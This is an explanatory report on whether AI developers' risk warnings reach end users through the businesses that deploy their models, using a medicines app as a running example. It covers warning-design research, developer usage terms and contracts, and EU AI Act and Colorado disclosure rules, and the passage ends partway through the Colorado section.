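# Do risk warnings from AI developers reach the people who use AI products?

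## The path from developer to user and the steps a warning must survive

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build AI models and rent them to other businesses, which turn them into products such as a shop's customer-service chat, a tutoring site, or an app that answers questions about medicines. Someone using such a product may have no dealings with the company that built the model, even though that company tested it and usually knows the most about how it fails. Contracts and some laws are meant to address this by requiring the business in between to tell users certain things or obtain their agreement. Makers of drugs, machinery and packaged software have worked under comparable arrangements for decades, so there is a long record of whom, if anyone, such arrangements protect.

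### Three parties and their documents

Suppose a small firm sells a phone app that reminds people to take their medicines and answers their typed questions about doses and side effects. The firm pays to use another company's AI model, which writes the answers. The app reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets it send text to the other company's computers and receive a reply. The company that built the model is the developer. The app firm is the deployer, the business that builds the model into a product and offers it to people. The patient typing a question is the end user. A child whose parent asks the app about the child's dose is an affected person, someone who doesn't use the product but can be helped or harmed by it.

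The industry's vocabulary differs and can mislead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses "developer" to mean a customer of the API, which here is the app firm. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), calls the same party an "operator". *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developers" for a narrower group, those who fine-tune or otherwise modify a model that someone else made. Chains can also have more than three links. Williams and colleagues note that a deployer may get the model from a hosting company, and the user may find the product on a distribution platform. One company can hold several of these positions at once.

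The developer gives the app firm technical documentation, a contract and a usage policy. The contract and policy set out what the firm may build and may also require it to tell users certain things. The developer also publishes a model card or system card, which reports the model's tests, limits and known risks. Askell and colleagues say Anthropic will use system cards, among other places, to be open about model behaviour that departs from its intentions. The patient sees the app store description, the app firm's terms of service and privacy policy, whatever the firm puts on the screen, and the app's answers. System cards are usually public, so the patient could read one, but would first have to find out which model the app runs on, and the firm may switch models without telling anyone.

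The app firm writes standing instructions that go to the model with every question the patient types, and the patient normally does not see them. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of such messages and may have different goals from the deployer. OpenAI may also insert its own messages without the deployer's knowledge.

A developer can reach users without relying on the deployer by training the model to include warnings in its answers. If the model is trained to express doubt about a dose, for example, the patient may see that doubt in the reply. OpenAI gives wrong medication doses as an example of the errors its models may make, and lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage. But deployers can override many of the model's default behaviours, and a model used through the API receives no reliable information about whether there is a separate end user or what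 that person sees. An app that shortens each reply to two lines may remove the expression of doubt. OpenAI pledges "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", but only in ChatGPT and the other products it offers directly to the public. It encourages deployers to follow the same principle but, subject to its usage policies, does not require them to.

Modifying a model also limits what anyone in the chain can warn about. Williams and colleagues point out that a deployer that modifies a model may have only partial knowledge of how the developer made it. The developer is also unlikely to foresee every modification. If the app firm trains the model further on pharmacy leaflets, the developer's test results will describe a slightly different model from the one answering patients, and the original warning about doses may be too strong or too weak.

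### Four kinds of message

Several easily confused kinds of message travel along this path. A risk warning states a specific way the product can cause harm and, ideally, what to do about it, as in "This assistant sometimes gives the wrong dose. Check the label or ask a pharmacist before you take anything." An AI notice states only that AI is in use ("You are chatting with an AI assistant"). A use restriction forbids or limits certain uses of the model, for instance in products for children. The developer addresses it to the deployer, often with some risk in mind, but the deployer can comply without telling users about that risk. A request for consent asks the user to permit something, such as sending health details to the developer's computers.

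Computer-security researchers make similar distinctions. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) separates warnings, which alert people to act at once to avoid a hazard, from notices, which describe the characteristics of something, and from policies, which set out rules people are supposed to follow. Cranor says that one message can belong to more than one class. The line "AI can make mistakes" is partly an AI notice and partly a risk warning.

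*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), which draws on research on product labels, lists four parts of an effective warning: a signal word to attract attention, a description of the hazard, an explanation of the consequences, and instructions for avoiding them. A designer may leave out any part that the rest makes obvious. The warning "AI can make mistakes" describes the hazard only vaguely and has none of the other three parts. If it appears under an answer about a drug dose, the patient has to work out that the number may be wrong, that a wrong number could do harm, and that a pharmacist could check it.

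A pass-through duty requires the deployer, by contract or by law, to notify or warn users, or to obtain their consent, where the developer does not do so directly. The duty falls on the deployer because it controls the interface and has the relationship with the user, while the developer may have no way to reach that person.

Informing patients and obtaining their consent are different tasks. The app firm can fulfil a duty to inform on its own, by putting the required words in the required place. To obtain consent, it needs the patient to act, usually by pressing a button, and if the patient refuses, the firm must do without whatever it asked for. A duty to obtain consent normally includes a duty to inform, since agreement to an unexplained request means little. Consent also leaves a record of who pressed what and when, which the firm can produce in a later dispute, but the record does not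 show whether the patient read or understood the request. Consenting to a risk does not reduce it. A patient who accepts that the assistant may get doses wrong is no safer unless the wording also prompts them to check the label.

### How a warning works, stage by stage

The standard account of what must happen for a warning to work is the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and co-workers introduced in 1999. In this model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who processes it in stages. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes a later version in which the stages are attention, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and finally behaviour. Processing continues to the next stage only if nothing blocks it.

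In the medicines app, the source is the developer, whose testers found that the model sometimes misstates doses. The channel carries the warning and could be a line under the answer, a page in the settings menu or an email. Attention requires the patient to notice the warning and then stay with it long enough to take it in. Comprehension means understanding that "dosing errors" refers to the number in the reply they just received. If the warning appeared at sign-up and the question comes three weeks later, the patient must also remember it. The patient must then believe the warning, which may be hard after twenty answers that seemed fine. Motivation depends on whether checking seems worth the trouble late in the evening when the pharmacy is shut. The final step is the behaviour the warning was meant to prompt, which is looking at the label before swallowing the pill.

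Researchers have also divided the process in other ways. In *Warning Signs*, Pepper (1989) uses a definition with three conditions: people must receive the message, understand it and act on it appropriately. Pepper also describes a scheme by the psychologist William McGuire that has ten conditions, including storing the message and retrieving it when it is needed. The number of steps is largely a matter of convenience.

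A scheme with a single source and a single channel has no obvious place for a business that decides whether to pass the message on, and this gap matters for AI products. Warning researchers knew of the problem from factories, where safety information may pass from manufacturer to distributor to employer before a worker sees it. Wogalter and colleagues therefore treat a warning as one part of a larger system, and count the organisations that deploy warnings as a group with its own requirements, alongside manufacturers and end users. The app firm is in the employer's position. It decides whether to pass the warning on at all and, separately, whether to put it where patients will see it.

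### Multiplying the steps

Since each step depends on the one before, the share of users whom a warning protects is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(protected) = P(passed on) × P(visible, if passed on) × P(read, if visible) × P(understood, if read) × P(acted on, if understood)

Each factor is a share of the people who got through the previous step. The last factor combines belief, motivation and behaviour. Splitting it would not change the total. If 0.6 of those who understand the warning believe it, and 0.5 of those believers act, the combined factor is still 0.3. The table shows how many of 10,000 users get through each step, first when deployers can choose whether to pass on the warning and then when they all must. All the figures are invented.

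| Step | Probability | Users left, deployers free to choose | Users left, all deployers compelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer passes the warning on | 0.6 (1.0 if compelled) | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Warning is visible in the product | 0.5 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| User reads it | 0.2 | 600 | 1,000 |
| User understands it | 0.7 | 420 | 700 |
| User acts on it | 0.3 | 126 | 210 |

The warning protects about 1.3% of users in the first case and 2.1% in the second. Even perfect compliance by every deployer, which no regulator could expect, would leave almost 98% of users unprotected by the warning. Raising a factor p to 1 multiplies the result by 1/p, so the largest gain comes from fixing the step with the smallest factor. If every user who could see the warning read it, and the other figures kept their starting values, the share would rise to 6.3%. If everyone who understood it acted on it, the share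 would be 4.2%.

Passing warnings on still matters. If no deployer does it, no users are protected, however good the wording, and in an app with ten million users, raising the share protected from 1.3% to 2.1% protects 84,000 more people. But the 2.1% figure is optimistic, because it depends on deployers who are compelled to display the warning making it as prominent as willing ones do. If the reluctant firms, which have 4,000 of the 10,000 users, make it visible to only one user in ten, they add about 17 protected users instead of 84, and the total is 1.4%.

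The calculation also simplifies how people behave. Cranor cautions that the steps are not strictly sequential and that people may skip or repeat some. A patient who passes over the warning on Monday may read it on Thursday. If each showing had an independent 0.2 chance of being read, five showings would bring the share of readers to 67%. Later showings probably have a lower chance because of habituation, the fall in attention to a warning that someone sees repeatedly.

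"Protected" is also a loose word here, because it includes everyone who checked a dose, and most of them would have found nothing wrong. If the assistant misstates a dose for one user in a hundred, then on average about one of the 126 who check avoids a wrong dose, and that person might have looked at the label anyway.

The multiplication can also underestimate how many people a warning protects, because it leaves out those who benefit without reading it. A pharmacist may see the warning and tell customers about it. Mayhorn and Wogalter mention research on warnings that people receive indirectly, from others. The app firm may also read the developer's system card and block all dosing questions, which would protect every patient.

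It also leaves out harm. A patient who reads that the assistant gets doses wrong may distrust a correct answer, or stop taking a medicine they need. Cranor argues that frequent interruptions about small risks may also teach users to ignore similar messages about serious ones. Pepper makes much the same point about product labels, and adds that reliance on warnings has too often led people to neglect other kinds of safety engineering. Experts on warnings generally treat them as a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot remove. In the medicines app, the firm could have software compare every dose in a reply with an official list and hold back any that did not match. That would protect even patients who never read the warning, but it costs more than a line of text, and a firm that has already met its duty by displaying the line has less reason to pay for it.

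## What developers' contracts require deployers to tell users

The firm behind the medicines app accepts the AI developer's terms when it opens an account. Depending on the developer, those terms may require the firm to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, or may require no disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not require deployers to tell users how the model fails. OpenAI required this for medical, financial and legal products until October 2025.

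### The terms in force in December 2026

OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents. The *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list what customers may not do with any OpenAI product. The *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features. The main contract with business customers is the Services Agreement (version dated May 2025). If the documents conflict, the service terms override the agreement, and the agreement overrides the usage policies.

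Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to every business that builds on its Claude models. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) have applied since March to firms that use Gemini models through the API.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
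|---|---|---|---|
| Must users learn that AI is in use? | Only for some generated speech | Yes, from public-facing chatbots and with high-risk advice and decisions | No such duty in these terms |
| Must they learn of its limits? | No | No | No |
| Must they learn which model it is? | No | No, expressly | No |
| Must they give consent? | Yes, wherever the service needs it | No general duty in the policy | No general duty in these terms |
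| Must a professional take part? | Yes, in tailored advice that requires a licence | Yes, a qualified person must review high-risk advice and decisions | No, but the terms forbid medical advice |
| May the product serve minors? | Yes, with a parent's consent | Yes, under extra guidelines | No |
| Who checks? | OpenAI, by monitoring use | Anthropic's Safeguards Team, by monitoring use | Google, by logging prompts and replies |
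| What is the penalty? | Loss of access or other penalties | A warning, reduced access, suspension or termination | None stated in these terms |

A deployer can therefore comply with any of these sets of terms without telling users that the model makes mistakes. Anthropic's terms come closest to a general duty to pass warnings on to users, but a deployer could satisfy their chatbot rule with "You are chatting with an AI assistant." That sentence has none of the four parts that Wogalter and colleagues list for an effective warning. Only a patient who already knows that AI models misstate doses is likely to take the word "AI" as a reason to check the dose on the label.

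The developers address their warnings to deployers. Google warns API customers that its services may give inaccurate content and tells them not to rely on the services for medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI states in capital letters that it does not promise accurate output, and makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the output suits the customer's purpose. Neither company asks deployers to repeat these warnings to users. The warnings may still help users indirectly, if they lead deployers to test their products more carefully. They also move responsibility for errors from the developer to the deployer, which gives developers a good reason to write them even if users never read them.

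Developers' contracts can specify in detail what a deployer displays. When a deployer pays for Gemini answers that draw on Google's search engine, Google requires it to show each answer with Google's search suggestions, and only to the person who asked. The deployer may not alter the answer or mix other content into it without written permission. Read literally, this rule would stop the deployer from inserting "check this dose with a pharmacist" into the middle of an answer, though probably not from printing it underneath. Google has no comparable rule requiring deployers to display its own caution about accuracy.

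Developers' enforcement has also moved away from reviewing what deployers' apps show users. According to the change log in OpenAI's policies, the company ran an "App Review" process for customers' products in 2022. That October it stopped making customers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI now requires prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model for their own features. Google may review applications that run with looser safety settings. For other violations it checks prompts and replies, which don't include notices displayed by the deployer's own software. Someone at the developer would have to open the medicines app to find out whether it displays a notice.

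### OpenAI's wording since 2023

The February 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) required consumer-facing products in medicine, finance and law to give users a disclaimer "informing them that AI is being used and of its potential limitations". The requirement also covered products that wrote or summarised news, and applied "where else warranted". A separate rule required chatbots to disclose that they were AI systems. This version survives in an unofficial copy whose change log matches OpenAI's own.

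In the same policy, OpenAI banned products that told people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, and it allowed tailored legal or financial advice only if a qualified person reviewed it. The disclaimer was therefore for the ordinary uses that were still allowed, such as an app answering general questions about medicines. But OpenAI let the deployer choose which limitations to mention. "AI can make mistakes" would arguably have been enough, and the app firm did not have to mention doses.

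In January 2024, OpenAI reorganised the policy's prohibitions into three lists, one of them universal, as Bai (2024) reported in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. Businesses building on the API could now offer tailored legal, medical or financial advice only if a qualified professional reviewed it and they disclosed the use of AI and its potential limitations. An app that gave only general information no longer had to tell users about those limitations.

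In October 2025 OpenAI went back to a single set of rules for all its products and dropped both the disclosure condition and the rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but do not require the deployer to tell the user anything. The change log describes the revision only as a universal set of policies across products and services.

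Replacing a disclaimer with a professional could help patients. A pharmacist who reads the reply before it goes out may catch a wrong dose that the patient would have missed. But OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". FindLaw, a legal information site, took the new rule to mean that a professional must examine the AI's results. A deployer might argue that it is enough for a pharmacist to help design the app, even if they never see a reply. The rule also applies only to advice that requires a licence, which depends on local law and is hard to determine for a typed question about side effects. For other advice, the 2025 text requires nothing in place of the disclaimer.

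Disclaimers remained in use after this change because deployers have other reasons to include them. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson advised businesses with health chatbots or legal information tools to update their disclaimers and user terms to match the new policy and stay consistent with consumer protection law.

The policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 still requires a professional's involvement but does not restore the disclaimer requirement. The rule on professionals now applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give others tailored advice. OpenAI also forbids them to state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. This limits false reassurance, since a patient who believes a "virtual pharmacist" is licensed may well check its advice less, but it does not require the app to tell users anything about its error rate. OpenAI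 still bans deceit and impersonation, so a chatbot that claimed to be human would presumably break the rules, but one that never said whether it was human might not. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), covers model training, young people, high-stakes uses, national security and model-access platforms, but not what deployers tell users.

In 2025, OpenAI prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, housing and employment without human review. Its 2026 text extends this to other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to services, including transactions and submissions. As with the licensed professional, no one has to tell the affected person that a review took place.

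Some deployers are still bound by older versions of OpenAI's policies. The Services Agreement binds a customer to the policies in effect at the date of the agreement, the most recent order form or a renewal, whichever is latest. OpenAI also exempts order forms from most policy updates made after both sides signed. A firm that signed a long contract in the summer of 2025 may therefore still owe its users the disclosure that OpenAI no longer requires of new customers, and those users have no way of knowing whether it does.

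### Whether other OpenAI terms fill the gap

OpenAI gives specific cautions in some of its other terms. In the service terms, it tells customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare always to verify the product's output, not to rely mainly on that output in decisions about a patient, and not to use the product to analyse medical images. It tells users of its financial products that data and output may be inaccurate, delayed or outdated, and that they should review important information first. These cautions are close to proper risk warnings, since they name a hazard and give an instruction, but they apply to products that OpenAI sells under its own name. In the clause relevant to the independent medicines app, OpenAI states that it does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment and leaves the customer to comply with the law. The app firm does not have to show that statement to patients.

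Generated speech is the only area where OpenAI clearly requires its customers to tell people something. Its Prompt-to-Voice feature lets a customer create a synthetic voice from a written description. Under the service terms, the customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not intentionally remove markers of its origin, and must require its own end users to do the same. For example, a storytelling app that offers the feature must require a user who posts a clip online to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated, though those listeners may never have heard of the app or OpenAI. OpenAI repeats in its instructions for programmers that customers should tell listeners and preserve watermarks. In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, OpenAI reported that the partners selected for earlier, restricted testing of Voice Engine had also agreed to disclose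 AI-generated voices to listeners.

This is the longest chain of pass-through duties in any of the terms compared here, and it carries an AI notice telling listeners that the voice is synthetic. The notice is nearly a risk warning, and may be all listeners need, if the danger is that they will mistake the voice for a real person, but it is little help if the voice reads out a wrong dose.

OpenAI's documents on its older speech feature are inconsistent. *Text to speech*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, says that the usage policies require a clear disclosure to end users that the voice is AI-generated, but the current usage policies have no such clause. In *Where is the Usage Policy for AI Voiceovers?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a programmer followed the guide's link to the January 2024 policy and could not find the rule there either. The duty may still exist, because the service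 terms oblige customers to use the API in accordance with its documentation, which includes the guide. But to work that out, a small firm would have to read the guide and the service terms as well as the usage policies, which it would naturally consult first.

### Anthropic's review and notice rules

Anthropic has required businesses to inform users since 2023, but has changed whom the requirement covers and what users are told. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required a business that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the content first, and to disclose that it was using Anthropic's services to inform its recommendations. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) extended both duties to other areas, including insurance, employment, housing, academic testing and automatically published journalism.

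Anthropic's current policy defines eleven high-risk areas, which no longer include journalism. The medical entry includes recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a medication, "including dose". A person with the training or experience to judge the recommendation, and the authority to change it, must review it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The individual must also be "clearly told" that AI produced the recommendation.

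For the medicines app, the requirements depend largely on how the patient phrases the question. If a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms, the reply is a dose recommendation, which a qualified person must review first. An app that promises an answer within seconds can hardly arrange that. If the parent asks how the painkiller works, the reply is general information, which Anthropic exempts as long as the app doesn't apply it to the individual's circumstances. Explaining a prescription that a doctor has already written is also exempt, provided the app adds no new recommendation. A firm that doesn't want to pay for reviewers will try to keep its product within these exemptions. Its patients then get the general notice that Anthropic requires of all consumer-facing chatbots, either at the start of each session or somewhere in the interface, but no qualified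 person checks the answers. The model can still misstate the standard dose in an answer that counts as general information.

Neither notice has to identify Anthropic, Claude or the model. In the 2023 and 2024 versions, the business had to disclose that it was using "our services", which suggests that users were meant to learn whose model it was. A deployer has ordinary commercial reasons not to name its suppliers, but if it doesn't name them, the patient cannot use the notice to find Anthropic's system card for the model.

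Anthropic has also changed its policy's wording on dealings between businesses. *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to business-to-business interactions. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) shows the phrase "specific consumer-facing use cases" still in the policy in spring 2026. The present text drops that limit and applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual, which includes screening and ranking job applicants. Suppose a software company sells a screening tool to employers. Under the 2025 wording, it could argue that the requirements didn't apply because its only customers were businesses. Now applicants must be told about the AI even though they never use the tool, and the software company, which has no contact with them, would have to get each employer to tell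 them. The requirements still don't cover business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual.

Where Claude controls machinery without a human approving each step, Anthropic requires engineering safeguards but no notice to people nearby. A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go into a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails. Limits on variables such as speed, force, temperature and dose must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model's output. For example, a device that delivers a drug would need a maximum dose that the model could not exceed. Warning researchers prefer this kind of safeguard to a label. Google, by contrast, warns its customers that its robotics models may behave unpredictably and that it has not tested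 them with all hardware, and it makes customers agree not to use them for safety-critical work.

### Stricter terms at other companies

Google's clearest protection for the public is a ban on using the Gemini API in any product that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) already contained this rule. Because it covers products that minors are likely to access, a general homework helper would struggle to comply even if its terms of service firmly excluded children, while a medicines app for adults might be allowed. Google also forbids customers from using the API to provide medical advice. Neither rule requires deployers to notify users, so if a deployer ignores one, the teenager or patient using the product has no sign that Google considered the use unsuitable.

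Meta's policy for its Llama models comes closest to requiring a true risk warning. The acceptable use policy, including the version for Llama 4, requires businesses to disclose to end users any "known dangers" of their AI system. If the app firm knows that its assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms, it has to tell patients so, and an AI notice would not be enough. But a firm that never tests its assistant will know of few dangers to disclose, and Meta has no prompts and replies to monitor when businesses download the models and run them on their own computers. Meta's licence for the same models also requires businesses to display the words "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. This requirement seems meant more for branding than safety, but it gives users the model's name, which Anthropic lets deployers withhold.

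Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Its code of conduct has required business customers to disclose when AI generates their product's output. Two companies whose apps run the same OpenAI model may therefore have to give users different notices, depending on whether they buy access from Microsoft or OpenAI.

### Consent clauses

OpenAI's Services Agreement requires the customer to obtain from end users "any consents necessary" to let the account's administrators do what the agreement describes and to let OpenAI deliver the service. Under the service terms for business versions of ChatGPT, administrators of an Enterprise account may be able to read, share and delete what employees type. For the medicines app, the consent most likely to be necessary is permission to send a patient's health details to OpenAI's computers.

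The agreement does not list the consents, supply any wording or set a standard for how clearly the deployer must ask. An older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, was a little more specific, requiring customers who processed personal data to give "legally adequate privacy notices" as well as obtain consents. Both versions deal with permission to handle information, so a patient can press "I agree" knowing a good deal about where their data goes without knowing that the assistant sometimes misstates doses.

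For minors, the deployer must again make sure that a parent or guardian consents. OpenAI does not say in the agreement what the parent or guardian should know before consenting.

An undated agreement from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, requires customers to include an acceptable use policy and terms and conditions in their contracts with end users. These documents mostly list what users may not do. The deployer can add a risk warning, but the terms are usually behind a click-through agreement, where users could miss a warning about doses among everything else.

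### Who pays, and who can sue

The contracts also settle which company bears the cost when a user is harmed, largely through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from a defined kind of claim. Under the Services Agreement, the two companies' promises differ greatly. OpenAI indemnifies the customer against claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. The service terms extend this protection to the output, with several exceptions, including cases where the customer or its end users disabled or ignored relevant safety features. In return, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's application or to the model's inputs or outputs.

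Suppose the app firm has paid OpenAI $5,000 over the past year, and a patient who took a wrong dose sues OpenAI and wins $400,000. The app firm must reimburse OpenAI for the $400,000 and its legal costs. Suppose instead that the patient sues the app firm, which blames the model. OpenAI supplied the service "as is" and did not promise accurate output, so the firm may have no claim against it. If the firm does have a claim, the agreement limits each side's total liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months, here $5,000, unless there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This cap does not apply to indemnities, such as the firm's duty to reimburse OpenAI in the first case. Some of these terms may be unenforceable, which the agreement's wording allows for.

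One defense of this arrangement is that it puts the cost on the party that controls the product. The app firm chooses the wording on the screen, and if it has to pay for wrong doses, it has a reason to warn patients or, better, to check the doses. But the firm owes OpenAI the same reimbursement under the indemnity whether or not it displayed a clear warning, so warnings save it money only if they prevent injuries or defeat claims. The arrangement also works badly for small deployers. A firm with $20,000 in the bank cannot pay $400,000, and its owners may not care how far a debt exceeds what the firm can pay. OpenAI would then bear the rest, which leaves it some reason to care what its customers tell people.

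The patient probably can't enforce the contract between the two companies. In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a principle called privity. Many legal systems make an exception for a third party whom the contract was meant to benefit. California law governs the Services Agreement for customers outside Europe, and the California Supreme Court set out its test for this exception in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). An employee had sued her employer's payroll company, claiming that it had miscalculated her wages. The court held that a third party can enforce a contract only if benefiting that party was a motivating purpose of the contract. The employee stood to benefit from accurate payroll work, but the court found that the contract's purpose was to help the employer, so she could not enforce it.

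A patient who relied on a disclosure clause would face the same difficulty, but could argue that the clause, unlike a payroll service, exists only to inform users. OpenAI's agreement rules out most of that argument by stating that there are no intended third-party beneficiaries and that nothing in it gives any third party a right to sue. Irish law governs the contract for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it also generally allows only the parties to enforce a contract.

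If a deployer leaves out a notice that OpenAI requires, OpenAI can suspend the deployer's access, or terminate the agreement if the deployer does not remedy a serious breach within thirty days of written notice. Either way, OpenAI loses a paying customer. Most disputes between the two go to arbitration, which rarely produces public rulings, so other deployers learn little about what the clause requires. A patient harmed by a wrong dose would have to rely on grounds other than this contract, such as the app's own terms, consumer law or product liability.

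## What the law requires to be passed along

Several AI laws require developers to disclose what they know about their models' weaknesses, but usually to another business, a regulator or the general public. When a law requires a notice to users, it is usually a notice that AI is involved. A developer and a deployer can therefore both comply with the EU's AI Act while a patient using a medicines app doesn't know that its model misstates doses.

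### The chain in the EU AI Act

The AI Act splits the deployer's role in two. The Act calls a firm the "provider" of an AI system if it builds a product on a model and offers it under its own name. A business or public body that uses the product in its work is the "deployer". The medicines app firm is therefore a provider, and a hospital that buys the app for its patients is a deployer in the EU sense.

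*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can serve many purposes, to give firms that intend to build on it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The duty has applied since August 2025, though developers faced no fines until August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Read broadly, the duty includes telling those firms about a model's known tendency to confuse milligrams with micrograms.

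The detailed rules require less. The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, size and licence, the format of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. The list does not include error rates or known weaknesses.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its template, the *Model Documentation Form*, marks each item for the firms that build on the model, for national authorities or for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises developers. App firms receive the maximum length of a prompt, for example, but information on what the developer did to detect bias in the training data goes only to the authorities, and only if they ask. The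 form has no field for known weaknesses or test results. Article 53 requires developers to record their evaluation results, but in a file for the authorities.

The code partly makes up for this by letting firms ask questions. A developer that has signed it must give a firm the further information it needs to understand the limitations relevant to its product, normally within 14 days. A careful firm that makes a medicines app would ask how often the model gets doses wrong, but it probably wouldn't think to ask about micrograms unless it had already seen the error. A firm with three employees may not ask anything. The developer may also withhold trade secrets.

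Once the app firm has the answer, the Act gives the firm some reason not to share it. Information obtained under Article 53 is subject to the Act's confidentiality rules, and the code includes a reminder to recipients to respect them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the firm against warning patients, even though a tendency to confuse two units doesn't seem like a trade secret and the firm could describe the problem in its own words. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation themselves.

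Some firms receive no documentation. Article 53 exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption makes some sense because anyone can test such a model, but small firms are the least able to do so.

The Act comes much closer to requiring a true risk warning when a system is high-risk. High-risk systems include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires instructions for use that state how accurate the system is, what may reduce that accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The business using the system receives these instructions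 and must follow them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 26*.

People affected by the system learn much less. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system" (text reproduced by activeMind.legal). A rejected job applicant may also have a right to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision (Austrian regulator RTR, *Deployer obligations*). None of these duties requires the employer to pass on the accuracy figures or known risks from the instructions.

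These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the requested standards by October 2026.

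The EU did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. This notice does not name any risks, and the EU delayed the instructions that must describe them.

That notice comes from Article 50, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces. The firm that builds the product must design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50*, the rule covers "chatbots, AI agents, and avatars". The information must be clear and arrive no later than the first interaction, so the app firm need only give it once. A separate duty requires AI-generated content to carry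 machine-readable marks, which software can detect but a patient may never see. Products already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add them. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small firms, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

### One weakness followed through the chain

Suppose the developer's testers find that the model confuses milligrams with micrograms in one out of 200 answers about doses. The developer records the result in its evaluation file, which the AI Office can ask to see. It also sends the app firm a completed documentation form that doesn't mention the problem. The app firm happens to ask about dosing errors and gets a full answer ten days later. The firm then puts "You are chatting with an AI assistant" at the top of the chat and changes nothing else.

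If the app is not a high-risk system, both companies have done what the AI Act requires, even though the patient has learned nothing about micrograms. Other laws may require more, in particular product-liability law, under which a missing warning can make a product defective.

Suppose instead that the app counts as high-risk and a hospital buys it in late 2028. The app firm must then describe the dosing error in the instructions for use. The hospital doesn't have to tell patients about the error, and that could be reasonable. The instructions could require a pharmacist to check every dose, and the hospital would have to follow them. Patients would then be safer even if they never heard of the problem. This reasoning doesn't apply to an app sold directly to patients, because no professional would check the dose before they take it.

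### Colorado's two-step design and its replacement

With Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, Colorado tried to regulate both what developers tell deployers and what deployers tell the public. The law required developers to give deployers documentation on harmful uses, limitations and known risks of discrimination. A developer that discovered such a risk had 90 days to report it to deployers and the state's attorney general, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Deployers had to notify consumers before using AI in important decisions about them. They also had to publish a statement of how they managed known risks of discrimination, so the public would have seen at least a summary of those risks.

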